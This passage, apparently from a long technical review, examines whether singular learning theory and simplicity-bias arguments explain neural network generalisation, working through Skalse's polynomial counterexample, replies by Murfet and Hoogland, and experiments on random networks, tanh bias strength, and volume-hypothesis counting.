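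Dmitry Vaintrob develops this objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the theorems, but argues that the error at finite n could be exponentially large in the number of parameters. He also points out that a tiny change to the loss can remove a singularity. Adding 0.000001 × (a² + b²) to the loss a²b² makes the model regular, with λ = 1. With 10,000 examples, this adds at most 0.02 nats to the total training loss, so the model still behaves as if λ were ½. The penalty doesn't start to grow at the rate given by the theorem until n exceeds about 10¹². A measurement at a realistic n may therefore look like evidence of a singularity even though the true loss has none.

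Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks the theory fails even as a rough approximation. One is a network that learns addition modulo a number, as on a clock face. Researchers have described Bayesian learning in this network with mean-field theory, which treats each hidden unit's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, and experiments confirmed their description. The network's free energy depends mainly on a fixed amount per hidden unit, given by an integral that need not be a rational number, rather than on the region around any singularity.

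The other example is a linear network that learns to reproduce a matrix as a product of two others. The network's free energy depends on the singular values of the matrix, which measure the matrix's strength in different directions. The theory works if some of these values are exactly zero and there is enough data to distinguish the rest from zero. But in the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values decrease gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the thousandth value is 6% of the first and almost the same as the next one, so there is no natural cutoff. According to Vaintrob, setting the smaller values to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. He leaves out most of the mathematics, and admits that his general arguments are not strong by themselves, since worst-case errors often don't occur in practice.

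In the theory's defence, Murfet told Filan that it agrees well with experiments on how the posterior jumps between solutions in small models, such as the toy model of superposition, a network that must represent more features than it has hidden units. But he said that the constant term is "not insignificant" at the sample sizes in those experiments, and that it isn't clear whether such jumps matter in very large models. In the comments on the post *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a reader pointed to a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet on how estimates of λ depend on an effective loss that differs from the true one. This dependence could explain why the estimates are useful at realistic sample sizes, but it would mean that they don't measure the λ in Watanabe's theorems.

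Vaintrob likes much of the experimental work on λ̂ but would describe it in terms of physics, as a measurement of heat capacity, rather than as evidence of singularities. This objection matters less for the first question, how overparametrised models can generalise at all, because one well-understood case is enough there, and in the a²b² model we can check the formula against an exact calculation. For the second question, it is a much bigger problem for anyone who claims that photographs or text put real networks near such singularities.

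Watanabe's theorems also require relatively finite variance. This condition limits how much the difference in loss between a parameter setting and the best one can vary from example to example, relative to its average. Under mild assumptions, the condition holds if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but no one can verify that for photographs.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

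The λ/n result describes a learner that averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior, but practitioners train one network and test it. The Gibbs generalisation error is a closer match, because it is the average error of a single setting drawn at random from the posterior. Even this tells us about trained networks only if training tends to end at the settings the posterior favours. Murfet told Filan that nobody has systematically addressed this gap, and that he doesn't expect anyone to close it soon.

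The random-label experiment shows how large the gap might be. If the labels are random, the best prediction is 10% for every digit, and the digit network gives this prediction when all 6,300 outgoing weights are zero. So λ is at most half that number, 3,150. With 50,000 images, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's loss will be at most about 0.06 nats per image higher than that of someone who knows the labels are random. Such a learner would leave most of the training labels unfitted, but the networks in the experiment fitted nearly all of them. Either gradient descent behaves quite differently from Bayesian learning here, or 50,000 images are too few for the formula.

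There is also evidence that gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior can agree. In the toy model of superposition, they seem to prefer the same solutions. Deep linear networks that start from small weights first learn a simple approximation to the target and then add complexity in steps, much as the posterior does as the amount of data grows. Murfet called it a big leap to assume that this agreement holds for networks in general. He thinks the question will come to seem academic if estimates of λ keep matching the structures that researchers find in networks by other means.

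Muta and Imaizumi avoid the posterior altogether. They prove that if any training method ends within a small distance δ of a setting w₀ with the lowest possible error on new data, then with high probability

true error ≤ training error + 96 √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here λ is the local learning coefficient at w₀, the constants L, B and C depend on the loss near w₀, and η is a margin that one can make small when n is large.

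This extends the theory, but the bound is very loose. In one of the paper's examples, a linear model with 26 parameters has λ = 7. Even if L and B are both 1, the square-root term stays above 1 until there are about 129,000 examples. The theorem also assumes that training has ended near one of the best possible settings, which is a large part of what a theory of generalisation needs to explain. λ enters the proof only at the last step, as an upper limit on the number of curved directions. Using the number of curved directions itself would give a bound at least as tight, so the theorem doesn't show that λ predicts generalisation better than ordinary curvature.

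### Losses that are not analytic

A smooth loss that isn't analytic may have no λ in the usual sense. For example, with the loss exp(−1/a²), the values of a with loss below t span a width proportional to 1/√(log 1/t), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of t as t approaches 0.

The functions tanh and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. Muta and Imaizumi tested their theorem about curved directions on small networks with GELU units and small networks with ReLU units, again setting the true function to zero. With GELU, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large curvatures. The ReLU results did not clearly support the theorem. Muta and Imaizumi note that GELU is now widely used, so the assumption of analyticity fits many current networks. It doesn't fit the digit network or others with ReLU units, and they leave extending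 the theorem to such networks for future work. The a²b² model and the tanh networks are analytic, so they can still be used to answer the first question.

### What the theory leaves to explain

In the same discussion in which he separated the two questions, Murfet proposed a way to use the theory on the second. He started from Watanabe's formula for the Gibbs generalisation error:

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

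Here L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, and ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the loss on individual training examples varies across the parameter settings to which the posterior gives substantial probability. In a regular model that can reproduce the true distribution, ν equals λ, so the excess error is d/n. The singular fluctuation also determines the generalisation gap, since the Gibbs error on new data exceeds that on the training data by 2ν/n on average. Researchers know much less about ν than about λ, and Murfet told Filan that they don't even have comparable bounds on it.

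If the Gibbs error is close enough to the test error of a trained network, the second question becomes why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. Murfet considers this progress, because it is far from obvious that the shape of the loss determines the error on new data. Skalse agrees that the reduction is relevant and nontrivial.

The theory doesn't explain why the three numbers should be low. For the tanh network with 100 hidden units, λ is 5 if the true function is zero, but 100, the value BIC would use, if the true function needs all 100 units. The formula for the error is the same in both cases. To apply it to photographs, one would have to know which case they resemble, and why they resemble it more closely for a neural network than for another singular model.

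## An overparametrised model that prefers the wrong function

Skalse's counterexample in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a polynomial with far more parameters than data points. He offers it as a model that satisfies the assumptions of singular learning theory but prefers an implausible function. If such a model exists, Watanabe's theorems cannot by themselves explain why neural networks generalise on natural data, even if they explain how overparametrised models can generalise at all.

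### Skalse's polynomial

The model has 15 parameters and computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only training example is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, as do infinitely many others. Skalse considers the constant function 1 the best guess because it is the simplest. But he claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function near x⁴ than near the constant. A Bayesian learner would then favour x⁴ and predict worse than an ordinary polynomial without the redundant parameters. Skalse adds that the same happens with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

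The essay originally had the products in the opposite order, with θ₁ as the constant term and the product of five parameters multiplying x⁴. A reader objected that the constant then had by far the lowest λ, because one could vary any of the other 14 parameters without changing the function. Skalse agreed and reversed the order. In fact, λ is the same for both functions in either version.

### Checking the claim

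The value of λ depends on the source of the data, so a single training example doesn't determine it. If every input were x = 1, all the functions that fit would predict equally well, and all would have λ = ½. Suppose instead that the inputs are spread over at least five different values, and that y is the true function plus normal noise. The excess loss is then the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, up to constant factors that don't affect λ. If the true function is x⁴, this is

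K = (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂θ₃)² + (θ₄θ₅θ₆)² + (θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀)² + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅)²

No two terms share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add. Each squared product contributes ½, however many factors it has, so λ = 5/2. If the true function is the constant 1, the first term becomes θ₁² and the last becomes (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)². The last term then rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the other four, so it still contributes ½. λ is 5/2 for every possible true function, the same as for an ordinary quartic with five parameters.

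Counting flat directions is misleading here for the same reason as in the a²b² model. If θ₁ = 1 and the other 14 parameters are zero, any one of the 14 can change and the model still computes x⁴, but they can't all change at once. For any quartic, the parameter settings that compute it form a ten-dimensional set, which leaves five constraints.

The functions do differ in the multiplicity m. A squared product of k parameters has multiplicity k if the true coefficient is zero, and 1 if it is not. The multiplicity for the five terms combined is 1 plus the sum of the amounts by which their individual multiplicities exceed 1. The last column of the table compares the prior probabilities that all five coefficients are within 0.01 of their correct values, assuming every parameter is uniform between −2 and 2.

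| True function | λ | m | Prior probability nearby, relative to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 51 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 3.7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1 |

So the learner starts with a considerable preference for x⁴ and ranks the five functions in the order Skalse wanted. This preference comes from m rather than λ, and m affects the free energy only through a term in log log n. With the original version of the polynomial, the learner had the opposite preference, so the reader who objected was right about the direction but not about λ.

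The printed example therefore doesn't show that an implausible function can have a low λ. The theory also doesn't predict that the model will do worse than an ordinary quartic when data is plentiful, since both have an expected excess error of about 5/(2n).

### A polynomial that does what Skalse wanted

A smaller model repairs the example:

f(x) = a + (1 + u³)x⁴

It computes x⁴ when a = 0 and u = 0, and the zero function when a = 0 and u = −1. If we again measure the excess loss by the squared errors in the coefficients, the loss when x⁴ is the true function is

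K = a² + u⁶

Here a contributes ½ and u contributes 1/6, so λ = 2/3. When the true function is zero, we can write u = −1 + s for a small s. Then 1 + u³ is about 3s, the loss is about a² + 9s², and λ = 1. By this measure x⁴ is less complex than the zero function, although few people would call it simpler.

This is because u³ changes very slowly near u = 0. The coefficient of x⁴ stays within 0.01 of 1 for any u between about −0.2 and 0.2, but it stays within 0.01 of zero only if u is within about 0.003 of −1. For an excess loss of at most t = 1/10,000, counting only the powers of t, the neighbourhood of x⁴ has about 21 times as much prior mass as that of the zero function. Including the constant factors, the areas are 0.0078 and 0.00010, a ratio of about 75.

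About 78 examples are enough to cancel this head start if the zero function is true, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise has variance 1. In that case, the loss of x⁴ is on average 1/18 of a nat per example higher than that of the zero function, and a ratio of 75 corresponds to 4.3 nats. With fewer examples, the learner typically gives more weight to the neighbourhood of the wrong function, but with many more it gets the answer right, as Skalse also says of his own model. He objects that theorems about large n don't explain good predictions from small datasets.

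The repaired model has only one parameter setting for each function, but redundant parameters are easy to add. Replacing u³ with u³w³ gives each function many settings and leaves the two values of λ at 2/3 and 1. The model can also be much larger, with 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, each with a coefficient of the form 1 + u³ and its own u. Then λ is about 167 for the function whose coefficients are all 1, and 500 for the zero function. All these models are analytic and can reproduce the true function exactly, so Watanabe's theorems apply.

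The function x⁴ and the sum of 1,000 features both have short descriptions, as we would expect from the argument about Kolmogorov complexity when the maps are themselves short to describe. Replacing the 1 in each coefficient with a sign chosen at random in advance could make the large model favour an irregular function, but the model's own description would then have to include all 1,000 signs. The repaired example therefore shows only that λ can rank simple functions in an unhelpful order. That is enough for Skalse's argument, because a learner that picks x⁴ when the true function is zero predicts badly, however short its formula is.

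### Murfet's reply about refinement

When Murfet first answered Skalse's essay, he said he wasn't sure which function in the polynomial example had the lower learning coefficient, λ. He didn't think it mattered, because he agreed that someone could build a model in which the zero function has a higher λ than x². But he thought Skalse was wrong to judge λ as a measure of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the amount of information needed to specify a program from scratch. The learning coefficient measures the information needed to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right, and that amount depends on the model.

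Halving the tolerated excess loss shrinks the set of good settings by a factor of 2^λ, or λ bits. For the repaired polynomial, λ is two-thirds near x⁴ and one near the zero function. Murfet warned against reading λ as the overall size of a region in parameter space, since that size affects only the constant term in the free energy.

Skalse replied that his example was meant to show exactly this difference between the two kinds of complexity. If λ measures only the cost of refinement, a low λ doesn't imply that a function is a sensible guess. He also called it a type error to say that a function has a low λ, because the same function can have a high λ in another architecture. As far as he could tell, he and Murfet agreed on all the technical claims.

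A later note, *Simple versus Short*, describes the same slow change in a less contrived setting, where the parameters describe a computer program whose symbols are sometimes misread. A symbol that doesn't affect the output adds nothing to λ, so shorter programs have an advantage. But a symbol that does affect it adds less than usual if the program can recover from misreading it. Suppose a program runs a calculation three times and takes a majority vote. If each run goes wrong independently with a small probability h, the result is wrong with a probability of only about 3h². Two programs of equal length and accuracy can therefore have different values of λ. According to the note, nobody knows whether training neural networks also favours such error correction.

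Patrick Foré objected to a different part of the essay, Skalse's statement that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". He pointed out that the learning coefficient λ depends on that map, and that the supposed preference in Skalse's example comes from an odd choice of map. Foré is right about λ. But the theorems hold for every map that meets their assumptions, and the user has to work out λ for any particular map. Skalse's criticism still holds if it means that the theorems give no reason to favour the maps of neural networks over those of peculiar polynomials.

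Another commenter didn't see how a preference for x⁴ over x² could count against the theory unless real networks shared it. If networks did learn the functions that λ favours, the commenter argued, the theory would be a better guide to deep learning than Kolmogorov complexity. But Skalse claimed that the theorems don't imply good generalisation from small datasets, and one model that meets their assumptions and generalises badly is enough to show that. The commenter's argument would be a good reply to a different claim, that the theory mispredicts what networks do.

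### Symmetries that depend on the function

Hoogland suspected that the polynomial was a special case because its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting. For example, doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ never changes the function. Networks also have symmetries that exist only for some functions. He gave the example of a ReLU network with one input, whose output is a chain of straight segments. Each hidden unit puts a kink in the chain. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears, and one can move its position along the line, as far as the next kink, without changing the output.

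A simpler function has fewer visible kinks, so it leaves more hidden units with this freedom. As a rough estimate, a visible kink adds 1 to λ, because its position and change in slope must both be right, while an invisible kink adds at most ½, because only its change in slope has to be zero. Hoogland expects other building blocks of algorithms, such as loops and conditional statements, to leave similar traces in the shape of the loss.

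This is a plausible reason for λ to track simplicity in networks, but his diagnosis of the polynomial is only partly correct. The settings with θ₂θ₃ = 1 form a smooth curve, while those with θ₂θ₃ = 0 form two crossing lines, and this local difference gives the functions in the table different multiplicities. In the repaired polynomial, the extra flatness exists only around x⁴. So flatness can be local without favouring the simpler function. Skalse granted that simpler functions probably have more local symmetries in neural networks, but said this depends entirely on how the model parametrises its functions.

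Hoogland also pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, but that changing the language changes it by at most a constant. He conjectured that λ might likewise differ by at most a constant between model classes. Skalse replied that this may be trivially true, because λ lies between a minimum and a maximum within a given model, so a large enough constant always bounds the difference in λ between two models. The result for programs is informative because program lengths have no upper limit.

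Hoogland then suggested that a network's symmetries might matter more than the other details of its parameter-function map. Many physical systems behave alike near a critical point despite different microscopic details, and networks with different architectures often learn similar representations. Skalse answered that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise noticeably differently because their maps differ. The CIFAR-10 results support him, since the convolutional network did far better than a fully connected one of similar size.

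Hoogland's most ambitious suggestion was that the shape of the loss might contain all the relevant information. Skalse at first thought that with infinite data the loss would at least determine the map from parameters to functions, but he later withdrew this claim. In one counterexample, the true function is zero, and the models θx and −θx have the same loss at every θ but compute different functions at every θ except zero.

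Carroll, too, thought the polynomial was pathological, and believed that λ and Kolmogorov complexity are reasonably well correlated in practice. He mentioned a small experiment in which the posterior gave more weight to a solution that used one hidden unit than to one that used two. Skalse agreed that the polynomial was pathological, and said that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he insisted that this is an additional claim about networks, which the theorems don't prove.

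### Data from a smaller network

The argument about a network with one more hidden unit than it needs is meant to establish that claim. Suppose the model has one input, one output and four tanh units without biases, and therefore eight parameters. If the true function needs all four units, λ is 4. If three units are enough, the fourth can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weight, so λ is at most 3.5. If the true function is zero, the formula of Aoyagi and Watanabe gives λ = 1. A Bayesian learner therefore needs less data when a smaller network could have produced the labels.

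The commenter who proposed the argument thought it was closer to a proof in singular learning theory than in Skalse's own framework. Skalse replied that one could probably prove it in either, given assumptions such as Bayesian learning and data from a small network. The commenter insisted that he was assuming something only about the world, not that the inductive bias of networks suits it. Skalse answered that the two assumptions are equivalent if one accepts that networks favour functions that small networks can compute. He thought this claim about networks was fairly easy to justify, so most of the explanation rests on the claim about the world.

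The repaired polynomial shows why he has a point. If real data came from x⁴, that model would learn quickly, with an expected excess error of about 2/(3n) instead of the 1/n of a regular model with two parameters. One could then "explain" its success by its low λ, just as the commenter explains the success of networks. The two explanations differ only in how plausible it is that real data come from small networks or from x⁴. Small networks are much more plausible, since they can compute a great variety of functions, but this is a judgement about data that cannot be derived from λ.

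*From SLT to AIT* gives a more recent argument that uses short programs instead of small networks. It considers a learner that gives equal prior probability to all programs in a fixed set, and shows that a standard bound on the learner's total prediction error holds if a short enough program generated the data. The bound makes no assumption about how the inputs were chosen, so unlike Watanabe's theorems it can cover new inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs. But it too assumes that the data have a short description in the learner's language, and showing this for photographs or text would be a large part of answering the second question.

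## Whether neural networks favour simple functions, and whether training is the cause

Skalse explains why neural networks generalise well on natural data with two claims. The first is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space than complex ones. The second is that training works roughly like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data, so it usually ends at a simple function. This bias helps generalisation only if simple functions suit the data, but researchers can test both claims without settling that question.

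### Networks with random parameters

One can measure a network's bias before training by drawing all its parameters at random, recording which function it computes, and repeating this many times. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and about 2,000 parameters, and it could express almost all of these functions.

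They drew up to 10¹⁰ parameter settings. If all functions were equally likely, there would be less than one chance in a billion billion that any two draws gave the same function. In fact, many functions came up again and again. When the team ranked the functions by frequency, the function in place r had a probability close to

1 / (88.7 r)

Here 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the formula has no constants to adjust. It gives the most common function about 1.1% of draws. If it holds for every rank, the most common 10¹⁹ or so of the 3 × 10³⁸ functions share half the probability. The team's estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude also assumes that the formula holds beyond the ranks they sampled, because 10¹⁰ draws can't reveal probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰. The curve hardly changed when the team drew the parameters from a different distribution.

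The complexity measure comes from file compression and is named after Lempel and Ziv. It reads a function's 128 bits in order and adds seven to the score for each new pattern it needs to build up the list. A constant function scores 7, and a function that needs twelve patterns scores 84. All the functions that came up often had low scores. They also tended to have short Boolean expressions, so the result doesn't depend on one particular measure.

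A set of 1,000 images has far too many possible labellings to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so the team calculated them from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network with random parameters. They checked this approximation on ten MNIST images, where labellings do recur, and it agreed very closely with a real network that had two hidden layers of 784 units. They then applied it to a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, here meaning that fewer boundaries between classes ran close to the images.

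### A ceiling on complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a general bound on the probability P(f) that random parameters give the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the parameter-function map but not on f. The bound comes from *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018). A short program that contains the map can go through every parameter setting, count how often each function occurs, and give the most frequent functions the shortest codewords. A function with probability P then needs only about log₂(1/P) + 1 bits, or about 11 bits if it comes up once in 1,000 draws. So complex functions must be rare if the map is short to describe, as the commenter on Skalse's essay had argued.

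The argument also requires the map to be non-linear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. The map must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which have a short description but look random to a compression program.

The bound is only an upper limit. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions the same probability would satisfy it with a = 1 and b = 0, provided no function is assigned a complexity above 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that a map is biased, only that any bias must take this form. A particular simple function can also be far less probable than the bound allows. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the combined probability of these outputs is limited, but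 the function a learner needs could still be one of them.

The bound also isn't specific to neural networks. Dingle and colleagues found the same pattern in the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the daily biological clock, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. Half of all RNA sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds protein structures and finite state machines to the list. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias.

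Polynomials can also favour simple functions. Dingle and colleagues mention a polynomial example where a similar relation can be derived directly, and a classical result by the mathematician Mark Kac shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose we draw the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 500,000 independently from a standard normal distribution and label a point 1 wherever the polynomial is positive. The label could switch up to 500,000 times, but on average it switches only about nine times on the whole number line, and about once between −0.9 and 0.9. Twenty equal stripes between −0.9 and 0.9 also have a short description, yet such a random polynomial would almost never produce them, so two maps can both favour simple functions but favour very different ones.

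A map can strongly favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues multiplied lists of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random entries, each +1 or −1, and kept only the signs of the results. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix has 1,024 random entries, so the map has no short description. When they instead built the matrix by repeatedly shifting a single row, the map favoured simple outputs, but only if that row was simple.

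### How strong the bias has to be

Testing whether a preference for simple functions causes good generalisation requires changing the preference and measuring how the error changes. This is hard with ReLU networks, because their preference barely depends on the spread of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used tanh units instead. A deep tanh network becomes chaotic if its random weights are large enough, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Its preference for simple functions then weakens.

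They kept the problem with seven binary inputs and used networks with ten layers of 40 units. They varied the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the training error was zero, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 labels.

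On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 had a much higher test error than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually ended at a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually ended at a more complex one. In a related experiment with 100 training labels and 10,000 samples, the strongly biased network found no solutions with complexity above about 70, and the chaotic one found none below that level.

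The chaotic network still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. In the ReLU network, the most common function is about 4 × 10³⁶ times as probable as the average, according to the formula for ranks.

A factor of 10²⁵ is too small because there are so many complex functions. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has the same total probability. Suppose instead that the probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), with α = 0.8. A function of complexity 20 is then about 10²⁴ times as probable as one of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so together they are about a million times as probable as all the functions of complexity 20.

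The strength of this bias affects how many examples a learner needs. If the true function has complexity 20 and each training label rules out half of the remaining wrong functions, a learner with α = 1 needs about 27 labels before the true function outweighs all the wrong ones that still fit. With α = 0.8 it needs about 45. With no bias it needs all 128 labels, so there are no inputs left to predict.

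The strength of the bias can therefore distinguish a model that generalises well from an equally flexible one that doesn't. The coding bound cannot make this distinction because it holds for both networks, which have the same architecture and the same number of parameters. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased learner's error grew steadily as they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target, but the error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed, because it rarely chose the extra functions.

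A larger σ_w also changes where training starts, so the higher error alone doesn't prove that the bias before training is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the complexity of the learned function without using training results. A function with error ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. They calculated this probability for the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied the average by the probability that random parameters give a function at that level. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w, three target functions and several training set sizes.

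The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers. Random networks with σ_w = 2 also gave more complex labellings of 1,000 MNIST images than those with σ_w = 1. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks with a strong bias towards simple functions lost some of their advantage. Images allow too many functions to repeat the full prediction, so they rely on the similarity to the small problem.

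All these experiments compare networks with other networks, so they don't show whether polynomials or decision trees have a weaker bias towards simple functions than the usual kinds of network. Mingard and colleagues attribute the same strong preference to Gaussian processes and kernel methods derived from networks, so it isn't exclusive to models trained by gradient descent.

### Small weights and short programs

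A recent theorem connects networks to Kolmogorov complexity by another route. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Every weight in these networks is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For a function f, take the network that computes f with the smallest possible sum of |w|^p over its weights w, where p is at least 1. As K(f) grows, the ratio of this smallest sum to

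δ^p × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

approaches 1.

The proof converts between networks and programs. One can describe a network with N non-zero weights by listing the weights and their positions. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, so the resulting program has about N log₂ N bits. In the other direction, one can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and add a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program.

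By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ. But the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 at that length, because the two directions agree only for far longer programs.

The theorem may explain how weight decay, which penalises large weights, could help a network generalise. With a correctly tuned penalty, the best possible solution would be close to the shortest description of the data. But the theorem doesn't show that training finds this solution, and it doesn't apply to the digit network or other networks without loops. Zhang and colleagues also found that image classifiers could generalise without weight decay.

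Musat's result doesn't support the idea that random parameters favour simple functions. Musat considered looped networks of growing size with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small total weight goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. So for looped networks, a link between small weights and short programs doesn't imply one between random weights and short programs.

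### Is training just a random draw?

Many researchers attribute good generalisation to the optimiser instead. Gradient descent tends to find some exact fits rather than others, as it does in linear regression, and perhaps it tends to find good ones in neural networks too. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that this can't be the main cause. Networks also generalise when trained by other methods, including some without gradients, and replacing stochastic gradient descent with plain gradient descent had changed the error by at most a few percentage points.

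*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which Skalse wrote with Mingard, Valle-Pérez and Louis, compares the probability that stochastic gradient descent ends at a particular function when it reaches zero training error with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. The posterior probability is how often the function would come up if one drew random parameters and kept only those that fit the training data. The two probabilities were closely correlated across a series of standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had a high posterior probability, and training mostly found those same functions. The researchers concluded that stochastic gradient descent behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and isn't the main source of a network's inductive bias.

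A close correlation can hide differences that matter in practice, because a factor of ten looks like minor scatter on a plot that covers many orders of magnitude. Suppose that accurate and inaccurate functions each have half of the posterior probability, and that training makes every accurate function ten times as likely relative to the inaccurate ones. Training then produces an inaccurate function in 9% of runs instead of 50%.

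*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) raises the further objection that the comparison relied on strong assumptions such as infinite width and doesn't directly apply to practical networks.

### Guess and check

In 2022, Chiang and co-authors proposed a related claim, the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, among the parameter settings with low training error, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find good solutions simply because there are more of them.

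One can test this without gradients by drawing random weights until a network fits all the training data, which is called Guess and Check. Pakman and colleagues discuss work that explains why this procedure could generalise. If a random draw gives the true function with probability p, the learner needs about 1/p draws on average, so it chooses from only about 1/p functions. The classical bound for a small class of functions then limits its error to roughly ln(1/p)/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the true function comes up once in a million draws, 600 examples would guarantee an error of at most about 3% with 95% confidence.

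This argument depends on simple functions having high probability, so Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They also call it either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the new data as well as the training set.

The experiments with Guess and Check went against the hypothesis. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that random networks that fit the training data did worse on new data than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Making the networks wider helped only the trained ones. Chiang and colleagues had reported the opposite, but Peleg and Hein argued that the difference came from proper initialisation and normalisation of the loss.

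Peleg and Hein used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because Guess and Check soon becomes impossible with more of either. A random network with no helpful bias would fit 32 two-class labels about once in four billion draws. Fitting 600 labels from ten classes would take about 10⁶⁰⁰ draws.

A 2026 study by E. Yang, X. Zhang and two co-authors (not the Yang and colleagues who measured compression) avoided this limit by borrowing methods from the simulation of molecules. They estimated how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance, rather than waiting for a perfect fit. Pakman and colleagues report that most of the parameter space with low training loss often had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent. But in one of the examples, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

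### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results disagreed because the later study used much more training data. They tested this with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1. Their base network had one convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 64 units. It had 75,958 weights in total, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks to count.

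The counting method, Wang–Landau sampling, flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that few networks have. The rare combinations aren't known in advance, so the method keeps adjusting its estimates of how common each combination is until it visits all of them about equally often. The final estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination. The longest run took 645 hours (almost 27 days).

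Among the networks that fitted every training image, one test accuracy was the most common, and the number of networks fell rapidly above and below it. A network picked at random from this group would therefore almost always have a test accuracy close to it. The table compares this most common accuracy with the average accuracy of trained base networks on the 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and number of training images | Random networks that fit the data | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
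|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

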